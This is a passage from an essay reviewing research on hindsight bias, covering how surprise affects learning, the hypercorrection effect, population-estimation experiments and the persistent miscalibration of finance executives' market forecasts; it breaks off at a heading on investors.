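The 2000 American presidential election looks like a moderate surprise. Ash describes a study by Sanna and Schwarz (2003) in which undergraduates predicted that Al Gore would win the popular vote by an average of 4.45 percentage points. The final margin used in the study was 0.35 points. Afterwards the students recalled having predicted 0.58, so they had forgotten nearly all of their error. However, Ofir and Mazursky's experiments and the items that Pohl and colleagues studied suggest that very surprising outcomes produce little or no bias.

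The evidence supports only part of a curve in which hindsight bias is small for expected outcomes, largest for moderate surprises and small again for extreme ones. The fall at the extreme end has better support than the rise from low to moderate surprise. Pezzo's account implies that expected outcomes should cause no bias, but Ofir and Mazursky found the usual bias even when surprise was low. Only Ash's result suggests the rise, and it was not statistically significant.

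Some of Fischhoff's own results count against even that. His students' memories were most distorted for answers they had found implausible. For the answer that Aladdin was Chinese, the surprise was 2.9 bits by their original forecasts but 2 bits by the forecasts they recalled. In the Nixon study, events that students had put at 5% were surprises of 4.3 bits when they happened, but by the recalled forecasts almost no event was a surprise of more than 1.7 bits.

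This may not be a direct contradiction. A forecast of 5% has much more room to rise than one of 60%, so ordinary memory errors will tend to raise the lowest forecasts even if surprise plays no part. A low forecast also doesn't always lead to strong surprise. A student might have given an event 5% without much thought and felt little surprise when it happened. Ofir and Mazursky classified outcomes by surprise rather than by forecast probability, so their results don't show whether a forecast of 5% is safe from hindsight bias.

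Pezzo argues that hindsight bias depends less on the size of a surprise than on how easily people can explain it. Christiano gave an AI gold medal at the IMO an 8% chance, which made it a 3.6-bit surprise, but by July 2025 the previous year's progress made it easy to explain. If he had not written down his forecast, it would have been easier to misremember than an equally bad forecast of something that still made no sense.

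A lasting surprise may also grow in memory. In a reversal, people remember their forecasts as worse than they were, which can make them update too much. Suppose the forecaster with the slow and fast views of a technology is so shocked by the milestone that she remembers giving it only a 1% chance under the slow view, when she had said 5%. Her recalled forecast falls from 10% to 6.8%, and her belief in the fast view rises to 88% instead of the correct 60%.

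## Does surprise make people learn?

The third step of Fischhoff's argument, that less surprise means less updating, holds only if strong surprises teach people more than weak ones. Memory researchers have tested something close to this by letting people make mistakes about facts, telling them the right answers and later checking what they remember. Remembering a fact is simpler than revising a forecast, but these experiments measure learning.

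### Confident mistakes are easier to correct

Suppose a woman is 90% sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. She gave herself a 10% chance of being wrong, so the correction gives her 3.3 bits of surprise. A man who was 30% sure of Sydney gets half a bit from the same correction. If surprise helps people learn, she should be more likely than he is to say "Canberra" next time.

Most theories of memory imply that surprising corrections are harder to learn, because a strong wrong belief should get in the way of the right answer. Butterfield and Metcalfe tried to confirm this in 2001 and failed, as they describe in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (2006). Their participants answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence in each answer and saw the correct answer whenever they were wrong. On a retest of some of the questions, they wrote down three possible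 answers to each and starred the one they believed.

Participants corrected 61% of the errors they had made with low confidence, 81% of those with medium confidence and 87% of those with high confidence. Butterfield and Metcalfe called this the hypercorrection effect. The percentages are averages over only the 23 people who had made errors at all three confidence levels. They had not simply forgotten their confident mistakes, since they included the old wrong answer among the three answers they wrote down for 77% of the confident errors, compared with 51% of the unconfident ones.

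In 2006 the same researchers looked for signs that surprise was responsible. Columbia University students answered questions while listening for a faint tone, pressing the space bar whenever they heard it. Some of the tones came within half a second of when the correct answer appeared. Students missed more of these tones when they were reading the correction to a confident mistake, and they were more likely to get a question right later if they had missed the tone. They also missed more tones on learning that a hesitant answer was right, so the mismatch with their expectations probably held their attention. In *Surprising feedback improves later memory*, Fazio and Marsh (2009) report that people remember even the appearance of surprising feedback better.

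The hypercorrection effect was smaller in the two tone experiments than in the 2001 study. Students corrected 82% of confident errors and 73% of unconfident ones in the first tone experiment, and 77% and 67% in the second. Most people who see the right answer remember it a few minutes later, whether or not it surprised them.

### When people really did know it all along

Someone who confidently names Sydney as Australia's capital often knows a fair amount about the country and may have seen the name Canberra many times. She only has to learn that Canberra is the capital. If that is why people correct confident errors so easily, surprise may have little to do with it.

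Metcalfe and Finn (2011), in *People's Hypercorrection of High Confidence Errors*, tested this explanation in three experiments. In the first, they gave people the right answers and asked whether they had known them all along. People claimed this more often after confident errors than after unconfident ones. The claim might have been true, but hindsight bias would also lead people to make it.

To tell prior knowledge from hindsight bias, Metcalfe and Finn had to test what people knew before giving them the answer. In the second experiment, they told people only that they were wrong. Some then picked from a list of possible answers, and others had to come up with a new answer themselves. On both tasks, people did better after confident errors than after unconfident ones, which suggests that the claims in the first experiment were not just hindsight bias.

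The third experiment could detect weaker knowledge. People who saw the first two letters of the answer were more likely to complete it if their error had been confident. When the letters appeared one at a time, people also needed fewer of them after a confident error. Metcalfe and Finn concluded that people were right when they said they had known the answer all along.

That conclusion is a little too generous. The experiments show that people know more about the answers to their confident errors than to their unconfident ones, so their claims to have known more reflect a real difference. But people could still exaggerate how much they knew, and comparing the two kinds of error doesn't measure by how much.

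Still, the result fits poorly with Fischhoff's argument that people who feel they knew something all along have less reason to learn from it. Here, people most often had that feeling about the errors they correct most easily, and their partial knowledge probably helped them make those corrections.

A forecaster cannot have known an outcome in this sense, because it had not happened yet, but she may have known about its causes. The forecaster with two views of a technology gave the fast view a 20% chance, so when the milestone arrives she already has a theory that explains it. Someone who had never considered the fast view would have more to learn and might find the lesson harder to remember. The first forecaster's partial knowledge could help her update, but it also makes it easier for her to say she had expected the milestone, which could distort her memory of the forecast.

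### After a week

The students in the tone experiments took their second test within minutes. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, asked people science questions, had them rate their confidence and showed them the correct answers. Half the participants answered the same questions again immediately, and the other half did so a week later.

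After a week, people still corrected confident errors more often than less confident ones, but they corrected fewer errors overall. Some people repeated their original wrong answer, more often when they had been confident in it. A confident error is therefore easier to correct, but more likely to come back if the person forgets the correction.

Fazio (2010), in *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect*, found that when people corrected a confident error after feedback, it was still corrected a week later. The two findings can both be true, since the errors that came back were those whose corrections people had forgotten. Whether an error returns seems to depend on whether people learn the correction in the first place.

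The same could happen to a forecaster who strongly believed in slow progress. A surprise might persuade her at the time, but if she later forgot what persuaded her, she would return to her old belief. This would look like a failure to update, although she did update at first and hindsight bias played no part.

### Predicting before the answer appears

People's confidence in their errors differs for many reasons, so experimenters learn more if they create the surprise themselves. Brod, Hasselhorn and Bunge (2018), in *When generating a prediction boosts learning*, did this by varying when people stated their expectations. They showed 36 students in Frankfurt pairs of European countries and asked which had the larger population. In one block, students predicted the answer before seeing the two populations, and in the other, they saw the populations first and then said which country they would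 have expected to be larger. Before and after each block, they ranked 12 countries by population.

Students learned the ranking better when they predicted first, even though the other block showed the correct figures for more than twice as long (7.75 seconds instead of 3.5). Pupils widen when people are surprised, and an eye-tracker showed that students' pupils widened at unexpected answers only when they had predicted first. The more their pupils widened, the more they learned. In a second task, students predicted the scores of real German football matches or said afterwards what they would have predicted. Predicting helped them remember the unexpected scores in particular.

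Asking people what they would have expected after they know the answer closely resembles Fischhoff's second experiment, and it has the same result. Brod, Greve and colleagues (2022), in *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information*, gave 23 pupils aged 10 to 14 facts such as how many in ten animal species are insects. The pupils' answers missed the truth by 2.36 on average when they predicted first, and by 1.63, about a third less, when they saw the answer and then said what they would have predicted.

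When pupils predicted first, they remembered best the facts that were close to their predictions or far from them. When they learned a fact first and then said what they would have expected, they remembered it less well the further it was from that answer. This fits the idea that hindsight prevents people from learning from surprises. But the comparison is flawed, because hindsight bias also changes the distances. A pupil who would have been wrong by five may say she would have been wrong by two, so the fact counts as only mildly unexpected.

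The pupils' surprise response did not predict which facts they remembered. A Covid lockdown had reduced the sample, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a link. In a second experiment, 28 university students made predictions about every fact, and a stronger response to a very unexpected answer did predict that they would remember it.

Other results with children are mixed. In Brod, Breitwieser and colleagues' *Being proven wrong elicits learning in children* (2020), children's pupils widened at events they had predicted wrongly, but children whose pupils responded more strongly did not revise their beliefs any better. In a second experiment, only children who were good at suppressing a first impulse learned from wrong predictions. *Seeing the Error in My “Bayes”* (2023) reports that the size of children's pupil response after a prediction correlated with a calculated measure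 of how much their beliefs changed. Being surprised and learning from the surprise may be separate abilities, at least in children.

### Surprise as a signal to revise beliefs

In *Learning From Surprise*, Munnich and Ranney (2019), like Foster and Keane, treat surprise as a signal of how hard new information is to explain with what a person already believes. If the information is easy to explain, the person adds it to what they know and changes nothing else, but if it is hard, some of their beliefs may need to change.

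Surprise can mislead people in both directions. Hindsight bias leaves people less surprised than they should be. People can feel strong surprise at something that should not change their minds, such as a freak event or a false report. They may also reject true information because it is hard to explain.

Munnich and Ranney illustrate the last failure with an experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Small (2002), which used the war between the British and the Gurkas from Fischhoff's work. Participants who gave two reasons why one side could have won thought that side more likely to win than a control group did. Those who had to give ten reasons found this difficult and thought the side less likely to win than the control group did. They seem to have taken the difficulty as evidence against the outcome.

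Munnich's own experiments support part of this account. In one, Americans learned that road deaths had fallen from 145 per million people in 2005 to 106 in 2010. Those who had first estimated the 2010 figure, most of whom thought it had risen, were typically "very surprised", while those who saw the figure straight away were typically "slightly surprised".

In another experiment, 95 eighth-grade students estimated two statistics a day for four days, on subjects such as immigration and athletes' salaries. They saw the true values and rated their surprise. Eight days later, students remembered the more surprising statistics more accurately. After twelve weeks, surprise no longer predicted what they remembered, but their answers were still closer to the true values than their first estimates had been, so the benefit of the feedback outlasted the effect of surprise.

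### Does the surprise cause the learning?

Surprise may accompany learning without causing it, since attention and prior knowledge also differ between confident and unconfident errors. If surprise helps people learn by drawing their attention to the answer, Fischhoff's argument still holds, because a person who feels no surprise will attend to it less. But forgetting the surprise later would then do little harm, as with the forecaster who works out what the milestone implies on the day it happens.

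Prior knowledge is a more serious alternative explanation. Butterfield and Metcalfe found that people tended to be more confident in their errors on easier questions, which are also easier to relearn. When they allowed for difficulty, the correlation between confidence and correction was only 0.11, though still statistically significant. In *Hypercorrection of High Confidence Errors in the Classroom*, college students in an introductory horticulture course also corrected confident errors more often, and those who already knew more about the subject tended to be more confident in their errors and better at correcting them.

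Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, report evidence that surprise alone is not enough to make people learn. In five experiments, they sometimes gave people false corrections. Someone who confidently gives a right answer should be surprised to be corrected, so if surprise were enough, they should remember the false answer particularly well. This did not happen in any of the experiments. But in the first, the correlation between confidence and memory for the correction was not significantly different for true corrections (0.29) and false ones (0.11), so that experiment is weak evidence on its own.

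When people's first answer was wrong, they remembered false corrections better the more confident they had been in that answer. Partial knowledge of the right answer is unlikely to explain this, since the answer they learned was false. Surprise, or the attention it brings, looks like a better explanation, although a plausible false answer may also be familiar to someone who knows the subject. Forecasters who have just been badly wrong may therefore accept a bad explanation as readily as a good one.

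People also learn from mistakes that don't surprise them. *Predicting as a learning strategy* points out that guessing an answer before seeing it helps people remember it, even though they are too unsure of a guess to be much surprised when it is wrong. The Association for Psychological Science's *Older Beats Younger When It Comes to Correcting Mistakes* reports that older adults corrected more of their errors than younger adults did, although the hypercorrection effect is weaker in older people.

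Predicting first can also make people more curious. In *Lighting the wick in the candle of learning*, people who predicted a number became more curious about it than people who came up with an example instead, and their pupils widened more even before they saw the answer. They did not remember more overall, but curiosity may be part of why Brod, Hasselhorn and Bunge's students learned more.

Surprise probably helps people remember, but only modestly, and some of its apparent effect comes from prior knowledge. The third step of the argument is plausible in this weaker form. Removing a surprise would reduce a forecaster's learning but not eliminate it.

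### Learning the answer and learning how sure to be

Even if surprise greatly improved memory, that would not show that people learn how reliable their own judgments are. Suppose someone answers ten questions, says she is 90% sure of each and gets six right. Her Brier score is 0.33, and she would have scored a better 0.24 by saying 60% every time. She remembers all the corrections and gets ten out of ten on a retest. If she then says 90% for ten new questions and gets six right, she scores 0.33 again, so her calibration has not improved even though she corrected every error.

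Hypercorrection experiments cannot detect this failure because they retest people on the same questions. Feedback can correct a person's confidence in a single answer. Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2008), in *Correcting a Metacognitive Error*, found that people who had given a right answer hesitantly remembered it better if they were told it was right. But feedback on one answer doesn't show a forecaster how far to trust the next.

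The closest evidence that the benefit carries over to new questions comes from a school experiment that Munnich and Ranney describe. Students estimated statistics at home, then explained their estimates in class and heard their classmates' explanations. They became better at estimating, even on topics the lessons had not covered, such as how long people sleep, while a class without these lessons did not improve. The lessons combined estimation, feedback and discussion, so it is unclear how much surprise contributed. The students also gave no probabilities with their estimates, so they may have become more accurate but stayed just as overconfident.

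Forecasting adds another difficulty. Canberra is the right answer every time, but one missed forecast is only weak evidence that the probability was wrong.

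## Experiments on whether hindsight bias reduces learning

To show that hindsight bias reduces learning, experimenters have to measure both in the same people. Researchers had repeated Fischhoff's warning for more than forty years when Quinn, Pezzo and Foster (2018) wrote in *Does Hindsight Bias Impair Learning?* that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly tested the link. Fischhoff's argument implies that more biased people learn less, because too little surprises them. Other psychologists expect the opposite, reasoning that if people misremember their forecasts because they have made sense of the outcome, those who misremember most may also have understood most.

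### Learning to recognise three painters

Quinn and colleagues trained 88 online workers for an hour to tell apart paintings by Cézanne, Degas and Morisot. The workers saw 25 paintings by each artist and then took a test of 60 multiple-choice questions. Guessing would give about 20 correct answers.

During the training, Quinn and colleagues measured hindsight bias in two ways, each on 30 paintings. For the memory measure, a worker estimated the percentage chance that each of the three artists had painted a picture. She then saw the picture again with the right answer and tried to recall her estimates. The bias was the gap between the recalled and original percentages. For the other measure, she learned who the painter was and then rated, from 1 to 7, how obvious this was, how likely she would have been to guess it and how surprising it was. The researchers averaged the three answers into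 an obviousness rating, counting surprise in reverse.

Workers with more bias on the memory measure did worse in the final test. Pezzo and Quinn had reported the same result in 2015 with an easier version of the task, so two studies now seemed to support Fischhoff. But memory bias no longer predicted the score significantly in a regression that included the obviousness ratings and the tests of working memory. A regression estimates how much each measure adds to what the others already predict. The obviousness ratings did predict the score strongly, but workers who found the answers more obvious got more of them right. Those workers also tended to have done better on a test of perceptual sensitivity before training. Quinn and colleagues concluded that high ratings reflected real ability, not arrogance, and that hindsight bias "appears to be unrelated to learning".

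The original correlation was poor evidence of harm anyway. Suppose one worker assigns 80% to the right painter and later recalls 85%, while another assigns 35% and recalls 50%. The second worker shows three times the bias and will probably also score worse, because at 35% she is close to guessing. But her bias may have had no effect on her learning, since she knew less and so had more room to misremember.

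People who know more show less hindsight bias, even when researchers account for their having less room to improve. Hertwig and colleagues used the RAFT model to simulate people who compare the sizes of German cities, learn the right answers and then try to reconstruct their original choices. Simulated people who knew 30% of the relevant facts had a bias of 34%, and those who knew 90% had a bias of 5%, measured as a share of the improvement still open to them. Real people show a similar pattern. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who were familiar with a task. In a study by Pohl (1992), researchers in psychology exactly recalled 33% of their earlier estimates, while second-year students recalled only 19%. People who remember their own answers well would show less bias and might well do better in the final test too.

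The null result in the regression is not strong evidence either, so "unrelated" overstates what Quinn and colleagues found. If the true correlation between bias and score were −0.2, a sample of 88 would detect it less than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 190 people.

There is also some doubt about what the obviousness ratings measure. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) gives a phrase for each of Roese and Vohs's three parts of the bias. The memory measure captures "I said it would happen", and the obviousness ratings come closest to "I knew it would happen". But a worker who rates a Degas 6 may have been able to recognise it easily, or may only think so now. Quinn and colleagues had no earlier judgment to compare the ratings with, so they could not separate genuine knowledge from exaggeration. Workers who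 are good at recognising painters could all exaggerate by two points and still do better than weaker ones. The ratings show that the feeling of having known something is related to skill, as Metcalfe and Finn also found, but they cannot show whether exaggerating that feeling does any damage.

### Hindsight bias as a by-product of updating

In RAFT, the model behind the example of Peter's forgotten bet, people misremember because the outcome has filled gaps in what they know.

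Hertwig and Hoffrage, in *Cognitive Reconstruction in Hindsight*, tested an early version of the model in 1996 with questions about cholesterol. Participants first learned half of the values for saturated fat, calories and protein in 36 foods. They also learned that saturated fat correctly predicted which of two foods had more cholesterol 80% of the time, calories 70% and protein 60%. They then chose which of two foods contained more cholesterol. In a second session, one group saw the true cholesterol values, and everyone tried to recall both their choices and the nutritional values they had learned. The model used each participant's knowledge to predict whether a recalled choice would move towards the right answer, move away from it or stay the same. It was right in 82% of cases for the group that had seen the answers and 87% for the group that had not.

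Hoffrage and colleagues reported two such studies in 2000, in which the predictions matched 83.5% and 69.5% of the outcomes. They also checked the most relevant assumption, that people's knowledge changes. After seeing the answers, participants remembered more of the facts as having favoured the right answer than they had before. Without the answers, their memories shifted equally often toward and away from the right answer. When the experimenters helped people recall what they had originally known, the bias shrank.

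Filling gaps in this way is usually sensible. Someone who never learned how much saturated fat two foods contain, but hears that one has more cholesterol, can guess that it also has more fat. If the foods differ in fat, this guess will be right about four times in five, while a similar guess about protein will be right only three times in five.

But the guess depends on assuming that fat predicts cholesterol. Peter likewise assumed that charisma wins elections when he inferred from Bush's victory that Bush was charismatic, so the victory could not count against that idea. If anything, the idea looks better supported, because he can now count one more charismatic winner. Fischhoff would recognise this as a weak test. RAFT's account of how people pick up new facts from an outcome also explains how a bad theory could survive a surprise. So the model's success at predicting memory errors is weaker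 evidence against Fischhoff's view than its description of the bias as a by-product of learning suggests.

Participants in the studies also returned to questions they had already answered. Their knowledge improved on those questions, but this doesn't show that they would choose better between two foods they had never seen.

Quinn and colleagues cite two other papers for the prediction that bias and learning go together. One is Hoch and Loewenstein's *Outcome Feedback: Hindsight and Information* (1989). As its title suggests, an outcome can produce hindsight bias and provide information at the same time. Someone who hears the answers to a quiz may overestimate how many she would have got right and still gain a better idea of which questions were hard. The other is a 2012 paper by Nestler, Egloff, Küfner and Back on judgments of personality. It uses a lens model, in which people judge something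 they cannot see, such as a stranger's personality, by weighing cues they can see. This model allows for a kind of learning that Peter missed, because an outcome can change how much weight a person gives a cue as well as what the person believes about it.

### Better estimates for new countries

More recent experiments test people on new questions. In *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge* (2021), Kreis, Pachur and Groß asked 292 people online to estimate the populations of 32 countries and later to recall their estimates. In between, one group learned the true populations of those countries. A second learned the populations of other countries. A third saw the same numbers as the first but believed they were film budgets, and a fourth saw no numbers.

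The groups that learned real populations, either of the same countries or of others, remembered their estimates as closer to the real figures than they had been. In the researchers' example, someone who guessed 35 million for a country of 47 million remembers guessing 39 million. The groups that saw film budgets or nothing showed no such bias. When everyone then estimated the populations of countries they had not yet seen, only the two groups with hindsight bias were more accurate than in their first estimates.

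The film budgets rule out a simpler explanation, that any number people have recently seen shifts their memory towards it. Kreis, Pachur and Groß accept that a more elaborate version of this effect may still be at work, in which people use the known population of one country as a starting point for a similar one.

The second group is the most striking because its members never learned the answers to the questions they had been asked. They had learned something general about how large countries are, and that was enough to distort their memory. *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation* (Kreis, 2025) gives an example of why such general knowledge is useful. A person might guess that Ethiopia has 40 million people, when it has nearly 129 million. If she hears a few true population figures, she learns that her scale was too low, and her guesses for other countries improve. Psychologists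 call this a seeding effect.

Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, linked hindsight bias to learning in two experiments. In the first, the usual method of causing hindsight bias also made people better at estimating things they had not been told about. In the second, improving people's general knowledge caused hindsight bias. For the first experiment, the supplement reports Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. For improved estimates, the factor was above 10,000 in both groups that received true values and 0.02 in the group that did not. For hindsight bias, it was above 10,000 in one of the feedback groups, 15.4 in the other and 0.01 in the group without feedback. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) is a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea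 with a changed method. In a dissertation that includes the replication, Kreis concludes that the same updating process produces both the bias and the better estimates.

These are the best experiments on the subject, and they are evidence against the view that a person who misremembers her forecast has learned nothing. They don't test Fischhoff's claim that people who hear the true population of Ethiopia learn less than they would if they remembered how wrong they had been. That could be true even if those people learn more than people who hear nothing. Testing it would require giving two groups the same populations and preventing the bias in one of them, but in these experiments every group that received new information had the bias. One team also did nearly all of this work, and the 2021 experiment is so similar to the second 2023 experiment that they may not be separate evidence.

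### Evidence of harm

There is less evidence that hindsight bias does reduce learning. Hertwig and colleagues quote Bukszar and Connolly (1988), who studied hindsight bias in judgments of business strategy and concluded that such findings "raise serious questions about the ability of humans to learn from experience". The study did not settle those questions. Someone who reads how a company's strategy turned out, and then thinks the result was foreseeable, has misjudged that case. To find out whether she also learned less from it, an experimenter would have to test her on another company. According to Quinn and colleagues, nobody had yet run a direct test of that kind thirty years later.

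The clearest evidence of harm comes from an economics experiment. Danz (2020), in *Never underestimate your opponent*, had people choose between a fixed rate for each unit of work and a tournament in which their pay depended on beating others. Before choosing, they observed some of their competitors' past performance. Danz varied whether they had information at that point that only becomes available after the fact. Hindsight bias made people overrate themselves against their competitors and enter the tournament too often.

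The experiment is based on the theory of information projection, in which people act as though others know what they know. Suppose a person has seen the solution to a puzzle and then watches an opponent fail to solve it. The puzzle looks easy to the person, so they conclude that the opponent is weak and that competing against her is a good bet. But the puzzle was hard for someone who hadn't seen the solution, so her failure is weaker evidence of low ability than the person thinks.

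Danz controlled who had the extra information, so he could attribute the difference in behaviour to it. This is an advantage over the painting study, in which Quinn and colleagues could only observe that some workers were more biased than others. The behaviour Danz found also costs people money, since those who enter too many contests lose what they could have earned at the fixed rate.

Danz tested whether people overrate themselves against others, whereas Fischhoff's concern is that they become too sure of their own answers. Danz's result therefore does not show that forecasters become badly calibrated. A chess player may wrongly think she is better than most of her club and still be right about 70% of the time when she is 70% sure of a move. A forecaster looking back could even make one mistake without the other. If she no longer has her forecast, an outcome that seems obvious makes her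 think she saw it coming. If someone shows her the forecast, the same feeling may make her former self look as foolish as the opponent who could not solve the puzzle.

### Do the results conflict?

Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different kinds of learning. The experiments on cholesterol, populations and painters tested what people know about the world, while Danz tested what they believe about themselves compared with others. Hindsight bias can accompany learning about the world and also distort people's beliefs about themselves, even in the same person. For example, someone who first guesses that a country has 35 million people and later gives a better estimate has learned about the country. But if she remembers her first guess as 39 million, she thinks it was wrong by a factor of 1.2, when the actual factor was more than 1.3. Over many countries, she would come to believe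 that she had been a better estimator than she was.

Groß and colleagues describe the improvement in estimates as a "recalibration" of people's knowledge of the numbers in a subject. The word can mislead here, because participants corrected the scale of their answers and the experiments did not measure how sure they were. A person can raise all her population estimates and still be far too certain of each one.

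Results also conflict because a single score for hindsight bias combines several causes. In Hertwig and colleagues' simulations, bias grew when people updated their knowledge more readily and shrank when they knew more to begin with. So the more biased members of a group should do better later if the group differs only in how readily people learn, and worse if it differs only in what they knew beforehand. Most real groups differ in both ways, so the correlation between bias and a final score could be positive, negative or close to zero even if the effect of bias on learning stayed the same.

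In the simulations, simulated people whose knowledge was partly false showed less hindsight bias than those whose knowledge was accurate (9.7% against 15.2%). Hertwig and colleagues had scattered the false facts at random, which made it easier to tell the cities apart on the first few facts considered and so left fewer gaps in knowledge for the outcome to fill. They warn that false beliefs distributed in another way might have a different effect. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a small hindsight bias as a sign of a good forecaster.

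This explains the painting study fairly well. The workers probably differed considerably in how easily they could tell a Degas from a Morisot, and such differences would lead people with more bias to score lower on the test. When the regression controlled for the obviousness ratings, which tracked that ability, the link between bias and scores weakened. That pattern is expected under RAFT, but it is also compatible with a small harmful effect of bias that a sample of 88 people was too small to detect.

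These results don't show whether hindsight bias keeps people from correcting their calibration, because the final tests measured whether people were right, not how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

### What an adequate experiment would have to measure

The experiment would have to begin by recording people's probability forecasts on many questions, so that the researchers know each person's calibration before anyone learns an outcome. People would then learn the answers to some of the questions and later recall all their forecasts. The questions whose answers they haven't learned are needed because people forget numbers anyway. Hindsight bias is only the part of the recall error that leans towards the outcome and does not appear on those questions.

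Experimenters would need to choose the delay before recall carefully. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Hell and others (1988) in which people showed less bias a week after seeing the right answer than immediately afterwards, possibly because they had begun to forget it. Fischhoff found more distortion after an hour than immediately. Memories of the forecast and the outcome both fade, and the bias may depend on which fades faster. Experimenters would also need to measure how surprised people feel twice, once when they hear the outcome and once when they look back.

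Finally, participants would answer a set of new questions, again with probabilities. Accuracy and confidence have to be scored separately on these. The woman who said 90% for every answer and got 60% right had a Brier score of 0.33. Suppose that after feedback she says 90% on 100 new questions and gets 75 right. Her score improves to 0.21, and the gap between her confidence and her accuracy halves from 30 points to 15, but only because she has learned more about the subject, not about how far to trust herself. If she had also recognised her limits and said 75%, she would have scored 0.19. If hindsight had instead persuaded her that she had known most of it and she now said 95%, she would have scored 0.23, which would still look like progress from 0.33.

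All this would produce another correlation unless the researchers also changed the amount of bias. According to Bernstein and colleagues, overconfident people show more hindsight bias than well-calibrated people. Poor calibration could therefore cause the bias rather than result from it, or each could worsen the other. Researchers can address this by randomly assigning people to groups that receive identical answers but differ in how well they can remember their forecasts.

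An experiment on whether hindsight bias reduces learning needs to reduce the bias without affecting learning in other ways. Nestler, Blank and von Collani (2008) found hindsight bias when people had to keep a two-digit number in mind, but not when they had to remember eight digits. A long number would also distract people from the answers, so a group with less bias might learn less for that reason alone. Showing people their own recorded forecasts is a better way to reduce the bias. A comparison group should spend the same time with the questions and answers but not see their forecasts. A third group could look at somebody else's forecasts. If it improved as much as the group that saw its own, the benefit would come from seeing how often forecasts in general go wrong, not from remembering one's own forecasts accurately.

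The sample might have to be very large. Suppose that showing people their forecasts removed a bias of 0.34 standard deviations, about the average that Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found, and that each standard deviation of bias lowered scores on the later test by 0.2 standard deviations. The groups would then differ by about 0.07 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 3,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham noted that general-knowledge questions can produce unusually large hindsight effects. Using those questions could reduce the number of people needed, but the experiment would then be about facts rather than forecasts.

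## Managers, investors, physicians and political experts after missed forecasts

People who forecast as part of their job should be more likely than participants in laboratory experiments to learn calibration from missed forecasts. They make the same kind of forecast for years, on a subject they know, and can lose money or reputation when they are wrong. Many of them still learn far too little, but hindsight bias is only one possible reason, and few researchers who studied them measured it.

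### Finance chiefs who keep missing

Every quarter, researchers at Duke University ask senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, to forecast the S&P 500's return over the next year. Each executive gives a best guess, a low figure that the return should have a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it should have a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If the executives were well calibrated, the return would fall between their low and high figures about 80% of the time. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey found in *Managerial Miscalibration* that it did so only 36% of the time. Executives who were badly calibrated about the market were also badly calibrated about their own firms.

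*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed the survey for longer, covering 14,800 forecasts by more than 2,800 people. The return fell inside the range 31.5% of the time overall, and only 24% of the time from late 2011 onwards. The best guesses and the actual returns both averaged 5.0%, but the average range was 14.3 percentage points wide, while the market's record since 1950 implied a width of 40.6. In a survey in early 2008, none of the 280 executives gave a range that contained the next year's return. Executives had given a return above their range a chance of 10% or less, and the same for a return below it, so each miss was a recorded surprise of at least 3.3 bits.

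To see whether executives learned from these surprises, the researchers matched 4,643 forecasts with the actual return and the same person's next forecast, allowing for differences between people and survey dates. Executives whose range had missed the return widened their next range by about 2.0 points, from an average of 12.3. Those whose range had contained it narrowed theirs by about 5.6 points.

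An executive who widened the forecast range by two points after each miss would need about 14 misses to reach the right width. People who missed on their first response widened their ranges by about 3.0 points, but by the ninth response a miss no longer led to a wider range. One executive made 44 forecasts, starting with a range 5 points wide. The running average of the widths reached 13 points after 17 more forecasts and was still about 13 at the end.

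Executives who started with the narrowest ranges, under 10 points, learned least. They widened their ranges by 0.3 points after a miss, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while those who started above 20 points widened theirs by 7.4. Only about half of all misses led to a wider range. The next return fell within the range 29% of the time for executives who had widened theirs, compared with 19% for those who hadn't.

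### Strong beliefs or faulty memory?

Boutros and colleagues explain this without hindsight bias. In their model, an executive has a belief about how much the market moves and holds it with a certain strength, which works like a number of years of evidence already seen. In its simplest version, the model comes to this:

new variance = (n × old variance + miss²) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of years the old belief is worth, and the miss is the distance between the return and the best guess. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the 80% range is about 2.65 standard deviations wide.

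Suppose an executive with the typical 12.3-point range sees a return 17.1 points away from her best guess, which is one standard deviation by the market's actual record. If her prior belief carries as much weight as 10 years of evidence, her next range should be 18.0 points wide. If it carries as much weight as 100 years, the next range should be only 13.0 points wide. The observed widening of two points corresponds to about 35 years. She has forgotten nothing and has reasoned correctly from her prior belief, but she is still badly calibrated because she was so sure of that belief.

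Boutros and colleagues take the initial miscalibration as given, so their model does not explain where such a belief came from. The market's standard deviation was 16% to 17% whether measured from 1960 or from 2000, so nobody could have seen 35 years as calm as the executives' ranges imply. On these figures, the learning also faded faster than it should have. Someone who widens by 3.0 points after a first miss holds a belief equivalent to about 22 years of returns. After eight more years of returns, the same miss should still widen the same range by 2.3 points, and nine quarterly responses may span little more than two years. The estimates for later responses rest on fewer people, so some of the difference could be noise.

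Hindsight bias could help explain investors' excessive certainty about their forecasts. Suppose an investor expects a return of 5% and the market falls by 15%, a miss of 20 points. If he later recalls having expected −2%, he remembers a miss of only 13 points. An investor who remembers every year this way will underestimate how much the market moves, which is the mechanism in Biais and Weber's model.

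Hindsight bias of a plausible size might explain part of the executives' overconfidence, but probably not all of it. If recalled forecasts moved a third of the way towards the outcome, as in the earlier example of a country's population, a true standard deviation of 17.1 points would seem to be 11.4. The resulting range would be about 30 points wide, twice the width the executives gave. To produce their average range, recalled forecasts would have to move about two thirds of the way to the outcome.

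The executives also noticed their misses. Their next ranges differed by about 7.5 points depending on whether the previous one was a hit or a miss, whereas they would have treated the two alike if they had come to believe they expected whatever happened. After an unexpectedly high return, they also widened mainly the upper part of the range. Some of the difference between hits and misses may be regression to the mean, because hits came more often from unusually wide ranges, which would tend to shrink anyway. Boutros and colleagues still found learning when they controlled for this.

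### Investors

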